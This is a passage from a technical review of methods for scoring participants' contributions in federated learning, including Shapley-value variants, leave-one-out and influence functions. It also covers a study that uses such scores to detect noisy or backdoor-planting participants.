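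The multi-round method avoids this because it starts each sub-model from the real global model, but it can keep lowering the score of a participant whose data are helpful on balance. Once the shared model has settled at 6, A's update alone would move it to 5, which is perfect, while B's alone would move it to 7. Together the updates cancel out and the model stays at 6. Yet the Shapley formula gives A two points and takes two from B in every further round of training.

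Training steps usually get smaller towards the end, so the errors should be milder in practice. But a consortium could easily overlook them. The scores in each row of the table add up to the same total under all three methods, so checking the efficiency axiom wouldn't reveal the errors.

*Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) leaves the one-round method out of its benchmark because that method's errors accumulate over the rounds. Later work usually starts from the multi-round method.

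Wei, Tong and colleagues (2020) developed a version that needs less computation, called truncated multi-round, in *Efficient and Fair Data Valuation for Horizontal Federated Learning*. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the server multiplies each round's scores by a decay factor that gives earlier rounds more weight, and skips rounds once the factor falls below a threshold. For example, if the factor shrinks by a fifth every round, round 21 counts for about 1% as much as round 1, and the server can probably ignore all later rounds. The drawbacks are that the scores no longer add up to the model's total improvement and that early rounds, which already tend to dominate, count for even more.

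### The federated Shapley value

Song and colleagues' multi-round method suits a group in which everyone takes part in every round. Wang and colleagues generalised it in 2020 to servers that select different participants each time. Let $I_t$ be the $m$ participants selected in round $t$, and let $v_t(S)$ be the performance of the global model after the server has applied only the updates of $S$ in that round. A selected participant's score for the round is

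$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{\binom{m-1}{|S|}} \big( v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S) \big),$$

and everyone else scores zero. The federated Shapley value is the sum of a participant's scores over all rounds.

The empty coalition's utility in each round is the performance of the current global model. The scores for one round therefore add up to that round's improvement, and the scores for all rounds add up to the improvement over the training run. If accuracy rises from 10% to 60% in the first round and to 80% in the second, the participants share 50 percentage points and then another 20.

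Wang and colleagues prove that only this rule satisfies round-by-round versions of the Shapley axioms. The proof is limited support for using the rule, because the multi-round scores in the example with A and B satisfy the same axioms. The axioms determine how to divide each round's improvement, but they don't guarantee that the sum over the rounds resembles the retrained Shapley value.

An exact calculation requires about $T \cdot 2^m$ tests for $T$ rounds with $m$ participants each. Wang and colleagues give the figure as $\mathcal{O}(T^{2m})$, which must be a misprint. With 100 rounds and ten participants per round, it would mean $10^{40}$ tests instead of 102,400. The number of tests depends on how many participants the server selects in each round, not on how many there are altogether, so the method can handle thousands of phones if only ten train at a time.

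When more participants are selected, Wang and colleagues use permutation sampling or group testing within each round. With only ten participants per round, meeting the error guarantees again takes no less computation than calculating the values exactly. The guarantees also apply to each round separately, so errors can add up. If the scores for every round are off by half a point, the totals after 100 rounds could in theory be off by 50 points, though about five would be more typical because random errors mostly cancel out.

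More recently, *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) has combined model weights from ordinary training with a different sampling plan. Owen sampling draws a probability $q$ between 0 and 1 and includes each of the other participants in the coalition with that probability. Averaging a participant's marginal contributions over all values of $q$ gives its exact Shapley value, because

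$$\int_0^1 q^k (1-q)^{n-1-k}\, dq = \frac{1}{n \binom{n-1}{k}},$$

which is the weight of a coalition of $k$ others in the Shapley formula. Spreading the values of $q$ evenly ensures that the sample includes small, medium and large coalitions. This can reduce the random error of the estimates, but it cannot correct errors in the rebuilt models themselves.

### GTG-Shapley: skipping tests

The multi-round method spends nearly all its time testing sub-models, so the obvious way to speed it up is to test fewer of them. Liu and colleagues took this approach in GTG-Shapley (short for "guided truncation gradient"), published in 2021. In each round, the server works as follows.

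1. It tests the global model before and after the round. If the utility has changed by no more than a set threshold, every participant scores zero for the round. Liu and colleagues call this between-round truncation.
2. Otherwise, it draws an order of the participants. It fills the first few positions according to a fixed rotation, so that everyone gets an equal turn at the front, and the remaining positions at random. This is guided sampling.
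3. It adds the participants' updates one at a time in this order, tests each rebuilt sub-model and credits each participant with the change.
4. It stops early, as in TMC-Shapley, once the sub-model's utility is close enough to that of the full group. This is within-round truncation.
5. It draws further orders and averages the credits until they are stable. In the experiments, this meant that the current estimates differed from the previous ten by less than 5% on average.

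Guided sampling helps because the participant who comes first usually gets most of the credit. In ten random orders of ten participants, each participant has a 35% chance of never coming first, whereas guided sampling rotates them so that each comes first exactly once. The stopping rule can end sampling too early, because a running average changes less as the number of orders grows and can look stable before it is accurate.

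Between-round truncation would stop the endless transfer of points from B to A in the earlier example, because the shared model no longer improves in those rounds. But with a threshold of 0.5, only the first two rounds would count, and A would score 7.4 and B 17.4, the reverse of the retrained ranking. Truncation can also hide misconduct. If one participant adds six points in a round and another removes six, the net change is zero and both get the same score.

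Liu and colleagues compared GTG-Shapley with Shapley values computed by retraining on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ten participants in five settings. In the simplest, all participants had IID datasets of the same size. In the other four, they held mostly different digits, had datasets of different sizes, had up to 20% wrong labels, or had noisy images.

With equally large IID datasets, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times faster than the next fastest method, truncated multi-round. GTG-Shapley's error was below 0.01 in every setting except the one where participants held mostly different digits. In that setting, TMC-Shapley, which retrains the models it samples, was more accurate than both the multi-round method and its truncated version. This is consistent with stored updates being less reliable for measuring contributions when participants' updates conflict.

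These were good results in 2021, but handwritten digits are an easy task on which even a small network soon levels off.

### Comparing updates instead of testing models

*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) avoids testing sub-models altogether. The server keeps a small validation set. In each round it trains the global model on this set for as many steps as the participants train on their own data, which gives it a reference update $u_{\text{val}}$. A coalition's utility depends on how close the plain average of its members' updates, $u_S$, comes to this reference:

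$$v_t(S) = \left( 1 + \frac{\lVert u_S - u_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}{\lVert u_{\text{val}} \rVert^2} \right)^{-1}.$$

If the reference update is almost zero, the server replaces the denominator with a small constant. It estimates Shapley values for this utility in each round and adds them up, as in the multi-round method. It trains one extra model per round, but after that it only compares lists of numbers.

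A perfect match has a utility of 1, and the empty coalition, whose update is zero, has a utility of 0.5. An update as long as the reference has a utility of 0.2 if it points in the opposite direction and one third if it is at right angles to the reference. It has to point within 60 degrees of the reference to beat the empty coalition. The measure is therefore strict towards honest participants with unusual data, unless the validation set contains similar cases.

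The server also uses each participant's running total of scores as their weight in the average, and gives no weight to anyone whose total is negative. Someone with a negative total can recover, because the server still scores their updates whenever it selects them.

The experiment used CIFAR-10 and 100 participants, of whom the server selected ten in each of 500 rounds. Systematically wrong labels were given to 20 participants in one version and 50 in another. The method achieved the highest final accuracy of the four compared in both versions, and with 20 mislabeled participants it gave all of them zero weight. However, many honest participants with non-IID data also got zero weight. This may be acceptable for training a robust model, but a consortium should hesitate to pay participants according to these weights. The scores measure closeness to a reference update, so they do not add up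 to a gain in accuracy, and the experiment did not compare them with retrained Shapley values.

### Networks without a server

In peer-to-peer federated learning, participants exchange models directly with their neighbours, and no server sees all the updates. A participant's influence also spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If A exchanges models only with B, and B also exchanges them with C, A's data can affect C's model two rounds later. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) adapts the multi-round method to this setting.

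In each round, participants send their neighbours two models, one from before and one from after local training. Each participant averages the trained models it receives with its own. It then calculates Shapley values for itself and the neighbours who sent it models. To do this, it rebuilds sub-models by combining the trained models of a coalition's members with everyone else's models from before local training. The earlier models are included because leaving out a neighbour entirely would also remove what that neighbour had learned from others in previous rounds.

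The participants send these scores, but not the models, to a coordinator. For each participant's model, the coordinator keeps a list of how much every participant has contributed to it. When participants average their models, the coordinator averages the lists with the same weights, then adds the new scores. If A has six points on B's list, and C averages its model equally with B's, A gets three points on C's list from that exchange.

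A participant with $d$ neighbours has to test $2^{d+1} + d$ models per round, which is 36 for four neighbours and 2,058 for ten. This number doesn't depend on the size of the whole network. Sending two models instead of one doubles the communication, although compression reduced the overhead to 13% in the experiments. A competing method called DICE, which tracks the paths along which influence spreads, needed up to 45.8 times as much communication.

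Anada and colleagues' printed formula for the local scores lacks the factor $1/n$, as does the formula for the server-based version by Liu and colleagues. In the local version, the mistake could affect the ranking because $n$, the number of participants in a neighbourhood, can vary across the network. In a star-shaped network of eight, the hub's neighbourhood has eight members, including the hub itself, and the others have two. If the software follows the printed formula, the scores calculated by the hub are weighted four times too heavily relative to everyone else's.

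The scores agreed only partly with the values from retraining. In a network of eight participants with four neighbours each, the rank correlation between the two was above 0.5 in all five data settings on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was 0.10 with IID data and zero when participants had different shares of wrong labels. With 25 participants, the correlation was often below 0.4, but the reference values were themselves unreliable because they came from only four random joining orders.

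A test with 100 participants was more encouraging. Removing the highest-scoring participants generally reduced the final models' accuracy more than removing participants at random, and removing the lowest-scoring ones reduced it less.

### How closely do rebuilt scores match retrained ones?

The best recent evidence for the multi-round method comes from Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*. They divided four image datasets among nine participants, giving each participant a different mix of labels. Three datasets were medical (skin lesions, brain scans and tissue samples), and the fourth was CIFAR-10. They trained a separate model for every coalition and compared the resulting Shapley values with the multi-round scores after ten rounds.

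The two rankings were nearly identical. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, averaged between 0.966 and 0.996. With nine participants, swapping two neighbours in the ranking reduces the correlation to 0.983, so the rankings typically differed by the equivalent of at most two such swaps.

The sizes of the scores also matched well after Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtracted the lowest score from every score and divided the results by their mean. This adjustment makes the scores 10, 11 and 12 identical to 0, 1 and 2. But if three companies divided a million euros in proportion to the original scores, the lowest-ranked company would get about 300,000 euros in the first case and nothing in the second. The test is therefore stronger evidence for using multi-round scores to rank participants than for using them to set payments.

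Wei and colleagues got much worse results in their 2025 experiments with ten participants. The table compares the relative errors of three rebuilding methods with those of IPSS. As before, scoring everyone zero would produce an error of 100%.

| Data and model | One-round | Multi-round (λ-MR) | GTG-Shapley | 32 retrained coalitions (IPSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, simple network | 309% | 83% | 85% | 2% |
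| Handwriting, convolutional network | 76% | 71% | 75% | 2% |
| Census data, simple network | 99% | 383% | 395% | 8% |

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues. Wei and colleagues did not rescale the scores, so their measure cannot distinguish a wrong ranking from a wrong scale. Scores in the right proportions would have an error of 75% if they were a quarter of the correct size, and 383% if they were almost five times the correct size. The λ in λ-MR is presumably the decay factor of truncated multi-round, which changes the total of the scores.

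That explanation works less well for GTG-Shapley. It adds up the rounds without weights, so its scores should have the right total, apart from the effect of truncation. Its error of 395% therefore probably comes from large gains and losses that cancel out, as in the example with A and B, where the multi-round scores have the correct total but an error of 190% after 20 rounds. Paying participants based on such scores would be a serious mistake.

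Rebuilding models did not even save time in these simulations once there were ten participants. On the handwriting data with the simple network, GTG-Shapley took 18 minutes and λ-MR took 63, while IPSS trained and tested its 32 coalitions in less than ten minutes. But the simulations used small models on one computer, which are quick to train. Between real companies, retraining would take much longer and would occupy everyone's machines, so using stored updates should be clearly faster. Stored updates also don't work for every type of model. Wei and colleagues could not apply the rebuilding methods to XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, because separately grown trees have no common set of parameters that a server could add updates to.

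Experiments by Anada and colleagues suggest that even the accuracy of the ranking depends on how participants' data differ. They compared several server-based methods with Shapley values computed by retraining, using eight participants. On CIFAR-10, the multi-round method's rank correlation with the retrained values was 0.95 when dataset sizes differed, 0.67 when the datasets were equally large and IID, and −0.50 when participants had different shares of wrong labels. The one-round method did better with wrong labels, with a correlation of 0.43. GTG-Shapley's correlation was negative even when dataset sizes differed.

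Anada and colleagues ran each of these comparisons once and tested the models on only 500 images. Accuracy measured on 500 images is typically off by about two points, which is enough to change the ranking of participants with similar contributions. A random ranking of eight participants would also have a correlation of −0.50 or lower about one time in ten. They also computed their reference values differently, replacing absent participants with dummies that passed on models without training them. The negative results are therefore weak evidence against any particular method, but they make it hard to assume that a correlation of 0.97 is normal.

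The test by Jaramillo Velez and colleagues probably favoured the multi-round method. All nine participants took part in every round, so nobody's score fell because they weren't selected. Training was also short, and participants left out of a coalition influence the stored updates more as the number of rounds grows. After hundreds of rounds, the sub-model for a coalition without B would start from a global model that B had helped to shape hundreds of times. *Ripple Shapley* is designed to account for this lasting influence by tracking how each contribution affects later updates.

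Rankings are also easier to reproduce when participants differ greatly. If one hospital has a thousand useful images and another has ten, even a crude method will rank them correctly. Five similar hospitals would be harder to rank. They could check the scores rebuilt from stored updates by training a model once for each of the 32 coalitions, using a smaller model or a sample of the data, and comparing the percentage shares as well as the ranking.

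None of these comparisons with retrained values used a language model. Fine-tuning often changes a pretrained language model only slightly, so the participants' updates may depend less on one another than in training from scratch. But many companies fine-tune only small add-on matrices that are multiplied together, and averaging the matrices separately gives a different result from averaging their products. The server would have to rebuild each coalition's model with the same rule it used for the real one. A direct test against retraining would be feasible for a small group, since four participants form only 16 coalitions.

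## How do leave-one-out and influence measures compare with the Shapley value?

A simple way to measure a participant's contribution is to train the model once with everyone and once without that participant. The difference in utility is the leave-one-out score:

$$\ell_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

With ten participants, leave-one-out needs only ten extra training runs, compared with 1,022 for exact Shapley values. Influence functions need even less computation because they estimate the effect of removing data without retraining. But both approaches measure only what a participant adds to the full group, which can be very different from what it adds to smaller coalitions.

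### Why overlapping data score badly

In the three-party example, the whole group achieves 100 points. It would achieve 90 without A, 90 without B and 60 without C, so the leave-one-out scores are 10, 10 and 40. The Shapley values are 35, 35 and 30, so C ranks last by Shapley value even though it ranks first by leave-one-out.

A and B score badly because each can replace the other. The group loses 10 points if one of them leaves, but 90 if both do. Two hospitals with identical data could both score about zero, even if the model would be useless without that data.

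The difference comes from how each method counts the synergies from the uniqueness proof. The overlap between A and B has a synergy of −40. The Shapley value subtracts half of that amount from each of their scores, while leave-one-out subtracts the full 40 from each. Leave-one-out also adds the full 30-point synergy between A and C to both of their scores. The leave-one-out scores add up to 60 instead of 100, so the method violates the efficiency axiom, although it satisfies the other three. Rescaling the scores would fix the total but give C two thirds of the money.

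Leave-one-out is still the right measure for some decisions. If C threatens to leave, the other two need to know that they would lose 40 points, which they can't learn from C's Shapley value of 30.

Wang, Dang and Zhou proposed a deletion score for horizontal federations, a variant of leave-one-out that averages the absolute changes in the model's predictions. Since absolute changes are never negative, a party whose wrong labels distort the predictions can score as highly as one whose data improve them. They tested the method on a cervical cancer dataset divided equally among five simulated parties, and measured the changes on the training records. They didn't compare the resulting scores with any measure of the data's usefulness.

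### How an influence function works

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s to modern machine learning. They calculate what would happen if a training example counted very slightly more or less, then extrapolate to estimate the effect of removing it without actually doing so.

Let $\hat w$ be the parameters that minimise the average training loss $R(w)$ over $d$ examples. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training minimises $R(w) + \epsilon L(z, w)$, where $L$ is the loss on a single example. At the new minimum $\hat w + \Delta$, the gradient (the list of slopes, one per parameter) must be zero:

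$$\nabla R(\hat w + \Delta) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \hat w + \Delta) = 0.$$

For a small change, $\nabla R(\hat w + \Delta)$ is approximately $\nabla R(\hat w) + H\Delta$. Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. Since $\hat w$ is a minimum, $\nabla R(\hat w)$ is zero. Ignoring terms that are much smaller than $\epsilon$ leaves

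$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat w).$$

Removing the example means setting $\epsilon = -1/d$. Multiplying the resulting change in the parameters by the gradient of the test loss gives the estimated increase in test loss:

$$\frac{1}{d}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat w)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \hat w).$$

A positive result means that the example was helpful. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If many other examples constrain the parameters, removing one example hardly changes them. Adding up the results for all of a participant's examples gives a score for that participant.

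### Where the approximation fails

The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum and that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Deep networks satisfy neither condition. Training usually stops early, and the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, so the loss curves downwards in some directions. Koh and Liang deal with this by damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal.

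They tested the damped version on an unconverged network with 2,616 parameters. For the 100 most influential examples, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, which is impressive given that the network violated the method's assumptions. But after removing an example, they continued training from the existing model instead of starting again, so a consortium can't use this result to judge how well the method would predict the change in loss after retraining from scratch.

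The effect of removing a whole participant is harder to predict than the effect of removing one example. Koh and Liang listed the effect of a hospital's patients on a model as an open question, because their approximation requires that the model not change much. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) also points out that first-order estimates can be inaccurate for groups. Adding a second-order correction made the estimates for linear models correlate better with the true effects.

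The one-parameter model from the previous section shows how large the error can be. A's data pull the parameter towards 4 and B's towards 8, so it settles at 6. Without A, it would settle at 8, but the influence function predicts only 7. With a squared loss, the influence function underestimates the shift by exactly the share of data removed, so the error is half the true shift for one of two equal participants, a tenth for one of ten and 1% for one of a hundred. The approximation is therefore worst for small consortia and, within a consortium, for the largest member.

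| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained Shapley value | 16 | 8 |
| Leave-one-out score | 8 | 0 |
| Second-order influence | 5.25 | −0.75 |
| First-order influence | 2 | −2 |

First-order influence makes B look harmful, although removing B would not change the group's performance. The two first-order scores also add up to zero. This happens in general because the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at the minimum.

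### Paying for influence

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019) faced this problem when they designed a payment scheme in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*. If the average influence is zero, payments proportional to influence also average zero and cannot compensate people for collecting data. They solved it by adding second-order terms for the changes in both the parameters and the test loss. With 1,000 data providers, this reduced the average relative error from 1.6% to 0.01% on a red wine dataset, and from 16% to 0.3% on crime statistics.

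Under their scheme, a provider also maximises its expected payment by reporting what it observed, if everyone else reports truthfully and it believes that its own measurement errors average zero. They present the scheme as suitable for federated learning, but a central organisation collects the data points themselves. The scheme also covers only linear regression, where the minimum is unique and easy to find.

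The scheme pays in batches as data arrive, and the payments fall quickly. If the organisation starts with 100 random points because it has no prior knowledge, then by Richardson and colleagues' formula, a data point that arrives after 100 others has one eighth the expected influence of the first. They consider this desirable because it rewards people for contributing early. The Shapley value averages over all arrival orders to remove such differences.

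### Following a participant's influence through training

Calculating an ordinary influence function in a federation is awkward because the Hessian depends on data that the server doesn't have. Xue, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Individual Clients in Federated Learning*, developed a method called Fed-Influence that works round by round instead. It estimates $\epsilon_t$, the difference between the model that the group would have after round $t$ without participant $i$ and the model it actually has:

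$$\epsilon_t = M_t\, \epsilon_{t-1} + \big(w_t^{-i} - w_t\big).$$

The term in brackets is the immediate effect of leaving $i$'s update out of this round's average. The term $M_t\, \epsilon_{t-1}$ is the effect carried over from earlier rounds. Without $i$, the other participants would have started the round from a different model, and each local training step multiplies that difference by $I - \eta H$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the step size and $H$ is the Hessian of the participant's own loss. $M_t$ combines these factors across steps and participants.

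This addresses the main flaw of rebuilt sub-models, which leave out B's updates but keep B's influence on the other participants' updates. In the one-parameter model, each round of local training halves any difference in the starting point. Once the model has settled at 6, leaving out B's update changes the average from 6 to 5, an immediate effect of −1. The total difference $\epsilon$ settles where $\epsilon = \epsilon/2 - 1$, so $\epsilon = -2$. The estimated model without B is therefore at 4, the same value that retraining would give.

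In deep networks, where the loss is generally not convex, $M_t$ can enlarge the carried-over difference instead of shrinking it, and the error bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds. In one test, the size of the estimated effect reached about $10^{11}$ by round 200. Xue and colleagues therefore check each layer separately. If a layer's carried-over effect grows in any round, they use only the immediate effect for that layer from then on.

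The estimated changes in test loss had a correlation with leave-one-out retraining of 0.99 for logistic regression, 0.80 for a simplified network without activation functions, and 0.62 for a convolutional network trained on non-IID handwriting from 100 participants. A correlation of 0.62 is high enough to suggest whose data to inspect, but it would be a poor basis for payments.

The method also requires extra communication, because participants send the server gradients from individual examples to approximate the Hessian. In the handwriting experiment, each participant sent 50 gradients for each of two local steps, which added 100 vectors the size of the model to its upload in every round. Gradients from single examples can also reveal more about someone's data than an averaged update does.

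### When leave-one-out and Shapley scores coincide

The two kinds of score differ only because a participant's marginal contribution depends on who else is present. Over one small training step, it hardly does. Let $g$ be the gradient of the validation loss at the start of the round, $u_i$ participant $i$'s update and $p_i$ its share of the data. If the utility is the reduction in validation loss, and absent participants simply contribute nothing to the step, then

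$$v(S) = L(w) - L\Big(w + \sum_{i \in S} p_i u_i\Big) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} p_i\, g \cdot u_i.$$

This utility is a sum over participants, so participant $i$ adds $-p_i\, g \cdot u_i$ to the utility of every coalition it joins. The Shapley value averages these identical contributions, so it equals the leave-one-out score. The server needs one validation gradient per round and one dot product per participant, without testing any coalitions. Cosine scores, which compare the directions of updates, are closely related to this formula.

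The result depends on how the server treats absent participants. The sub-models rebuilt in the previous section divide by the coalition's total data, so the remaining updates get more weight when someone is missing. Suppose ten participants have equally large datasets. Applied alone at full weight, nine of their updates would each reduce the loss by 10 points and the tenth would reduce it by 5. If every update keeps a weight of 1/10 no matter who is absent, the tenth participant scores 0.5. If the server averages over each coalition instead, the same participant scores about −0.46, because adding a weaker update to a coalition dilutes the stronger ones. A consortium should choose between these methods before it starts paying participants, since the choice can turn a reward into a penalty.

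### In-run Data Shapley

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use the linear approximation to score individual training examples while a single model trains. The players in each step are the examples in the current batch, and an example's total score is the sum of its scores over all the steps in which it appears. They argue that this measures contributions to the model that was actually trained, whereas retraining measures contributions to an average model that the algorithm might produce. This argument is reasonable for a consortium that sells one particular model.

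A purely linear score ignores overlap, so two identical examples both get full credit. The second-order version corrects this with the Hessian $H$ of the validation loss. In the federated notation, with $x_i = p_i u_i$, it becomes

$$\phi_i \approx -g \cdot x_i - \frac{1}{2}\, x_i^{\top} H \sum_j x_j.$$

Suppose one update would reduce the loss by 8 points and two identical updates would together reduce it by 12, while the linear approximation predicts 10 and 20. Each participant then gets a linear score of 10, a second-order Shapley score of 6 and a leave-one-out score of 4. As in the example with A and B, the Shapley value splits the overlap between the two participants, while leave-one-out subtracts all of it from each participant's score.

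Wang, Mittal and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For a single training step, the linear approximation of the change in loss was generally off by less than 10%, and the second-order approximation by less than 4%. Calculating linear scores added almost nothing to the training time, while calculating second-order scores roughly doubled it. About 16% of the training texts had negative second-order scores. When the researchers removed these texts and retrained the model, it reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer steps. Removing texts according to an influence function also helped, but slightly less.

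These errors would probably be larger in federated learning, because a participant typically takes many local steps before sending its update, and the approximation gets worse as the model moves further. The server also needs validation data before training starts, a limitation that *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasises. If the data isn't available by then, the server has to store intermediate models and calculate the scores later.

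*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that the original method also does not directly extend to Adam, a popular training algorithm that rescales each parameter's steps. This limitation matters less for scoring participants, because a federated server that simply averages updates can take the dot product with any update it receives, regardless of how the participant trained.

### Ripple Shapley

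In-run scores count only the immediate effect of each step. *Ripple Shapley*, published in 2026, adds the effects on later rounds.

1. During local training, each participant estimates how much each of its examples changes the validation loss. Multiplied by the participant's share of the data, this is the "drop" term.
2. Participants send the server their updates, these estimates and a summary of their Hessians.
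3. The server estimates how the effect of each update changes as it passes through later rounds, multiplying it by $I - \eta H$ for each one. Here $H$ is the averaged Hessian of the participants' losses.
4. It adds up the effects on the loss in each of these later rounds to get the "ripple" term. Most of the ripple values that the researchers plotted had levelled off after 20 rounds, so they suggest stopping there.

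The multiplication is essentially the one in Fed-Influence. To reduce computation, the server uses only the Hessian's most important directions, 20 per round in the experiments. The researchers trained models on MNIST and CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds and averaged the running times. Ordinary training took 481 seconds, and training with Ripple Shapley took 985. S-FedAvg, which samples Shapley values to filter out unhelpful participants, took 4,532 seconds. The federated Shapley value took 48,283 seconds, and a newer variant, AFedSV+, took 61,438 seconds, or about 17 hours.

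These times come from simulations on two graphics cards, so they don't include the time needed to send data over a real network. Each participant's Hessian summary contains 20 vectors, each with as many entries as the model has parameters. Without compression, this would make the participant's uploads about 21 times larger.

The researchers tested the scores' accuracy by checking whether using them helped the server train a better model. They based half of each participant's weight on its score and half on the size of its dataset. When some participants had images from classes that didn't belong in the task, the final model was on average over 10% more accurate than with competing methods. In other settings with noisy or unbalanced data, it did about as well or better. The researchers chose not to compare the scores with exact Shapley values, because they doubt that a close numerical match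 would show that the scores are useful in practice. The results therefore support using the scores to weight updates, but don't show whether the scores approximate Shapley values.

If an update permanently lowers the loss by one point, the ripple term counts that point again in every later round, up to the chosen limit, so the scores no longer add up to the model's improvement. The researchers claim approximate versions of symmetry, the null-player property and additivity, but not efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the total.

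In the one-parameter model, Ripple Shapley also keeps lowering B's total after the model has settled at 6, because it adds the same scores again in every round. For each round, the linear approximation gives A one point for its immediate effect, then a half, a quarter and so on for later rounds. The total is 2 for A and −2 for B, exactly the first-order influence scores. They match because the powers of $I - \eta H$ sum to the inverse Hessian divided by $\eta$.

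### Finding noisy and backdoored participants

Wang, Rausch and colleagues compared leave-one-out and Shapley scores in 2020. They calculated both within each round from stored updates, then summed each score across rounds. Such per-round scores are still common baselines, for example in *Towards Fair, Robust and Efficient Client Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2024).

There were 100 participants, and the server selected ten at random in each round. In the first experiment, 20 participants had wrong labels, making up 10% of their labels on MNIST and 3% on CIFAR-10. The researchers inspected participants from the lowest score upwards and counted how many noisy ones they had found. With IID data, the two methods did about equally well. With non-IID data, where most participants held only one or two kinds of digit on MNIST, the researchers found the noisy participants sooner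 using Shapley scores.

Their explanation is that models trained on unusual local data diverge from the global model, and leave-one-out evaluates each update only against the largest coalition. Test noise probably contributes too, because removing one of ten updates changes the average only slightly, and the resulting difference in accuracy may be smaller than the measurement error. Shapley scores also use small coalitions, in which a bad update has more weight.

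In the second experiment, an attacker controlled 30% of the participants and used them to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify chosen images while it performs normally on others. Shapley scores were again more effective for finding the compromised participants. With non-IID data, however, some honest participants also had low scores, which made the compromised ones harder to pick out.

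Detection improved considerably when Wang, Rausch and colleagues rescaled each round's scores to the same overall size before adding them up. Without rescaling, early rounds dominate the total because the model improves fastest then. The rescaled scores violate efficiency and additivity, so a server might use them to find suspicious participants and keep the original scores for payments.

Leave-one-out did better in one case. The researchers repeated the training while leaving out the lowest-scoring participants in each round. On non-IID digits, when they left out only a small share, leave-one-out scores led to a more accurate model than Shapley scores did. They suspect that the Shapley scores were biased against participants whom the server had rarely selected. This seems plausible, since the digit experiment had only ten rounds, with ten participants selected in each. Each of the 100 participants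 would be selected once on average, and about 35 would never be selected.

### When the parties hold different columns

In a vertical federation, such as one between an insurer and a retailer with the same customers, the parties' models have different inputs, so the server cannot average them with FedAvg or rebuild a coalition's model by adding up updates. Overlap is still a problem for leave-one-out, because if both companies know a customer's income, neither may get much credit for it. Wang, Dang and Zhou estimated Shapley values by replacing a party's features with typical values, such as medians, and observing how the predictions changed. This avoids retraining, but it measures how much the finished model relies on those features, not how well the other parties could have done without them. *Fair and Efficient Contribution Valuation for Vertical Federated Learning* (Fan, Fang and colleagues,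 2024) introduced VerFedSV, which calculates Shapley values during training. According to *A Survey on Contribution Evaluation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024), it uses the parties' embeddings, the numerical summaries they compute from their own columns, at several points in time. The survey also covers DIG-FL, which estimates Shapley values without retraining in both kinds of federation and was proposed in *Efficient Participant Contribution Evaluation for Horizontal and Vertical Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). *PS-MI*, by Zhou, Yan and colleagues, instead uses mutual information, which measures how much one set of data reveals about another. There is less research to choose from than for horizontal federations, as *Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) observed.

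## Can participants be scored without a test set?

Nearly all the methods described so far need a test set, either to measure the accuracy of coalitions' models or to calculate a reference gradient. A consortium may not have one that all its members accept. Cosine scores use the participants' own updates instead. A participant scores well if its update points in roughly the same direction as the group's total update. These scores take very little computation, but they measure agreement with the group, and a participant's update can differ from the group's because its data contains useful information that the others' data lacks.

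### Who supplies the test set

The server has no data of its own. *Redefining Contributions* (Tastan, Fares and colleagues, 2024) points out that participants can't simply send it some, because privacy was the reason for using federated learning. Public data may not resemble the participants' own. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest that each participant could produce synthetic test data, with noise added for privacy, for the server to combine. But each participant would then influence the test used to score it.

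The scores also depend on the mix of test data. Tastan and colleagues use skin images from six medical centres, whose test sets range from 88 to 2,483 images. If these were pooled, the largest centre would supply 53% of the images and the smallest 2%, so the scores would mostly reflect performance on the largest centre's patients. Taking 88 images from each centre would balance the test set, but the resulting 528 images would be too few to measure small differences in accuracy.

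In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021) also point to the cost of obtaining and preparing test data, and to the time that testing takes. In their experiment on handwritten digits with ten participants, estimating Shapley values from validation accuracy took more than three hours, 141 times as long as the training itself, while their own method, based on cosine similarity, took five seconds.

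### The cosine gradient Shapley value

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues use this cosine as the utility function in each round.

1. The server rescales every participant's update to the same length $\Gamma$, which gives $u_i$.
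2. It adds up the rescaled updates, using weights $r_i$ that sum to 1. The total for the full group is $u_N$, and the total for a coalition $S$ is $u_S$.
3. The utility of the coalition is $v(S) = \cos(u_S, u_N)$.

The cosine gradient Shapley value is the ordinary Shapley value for this utility. Calculating it exactly still requires all $2^n$ coalitions, so Xu and colleagues propose a shortcut, which is to score each participant by the cosine between its own update and the total:

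$$\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N).$$

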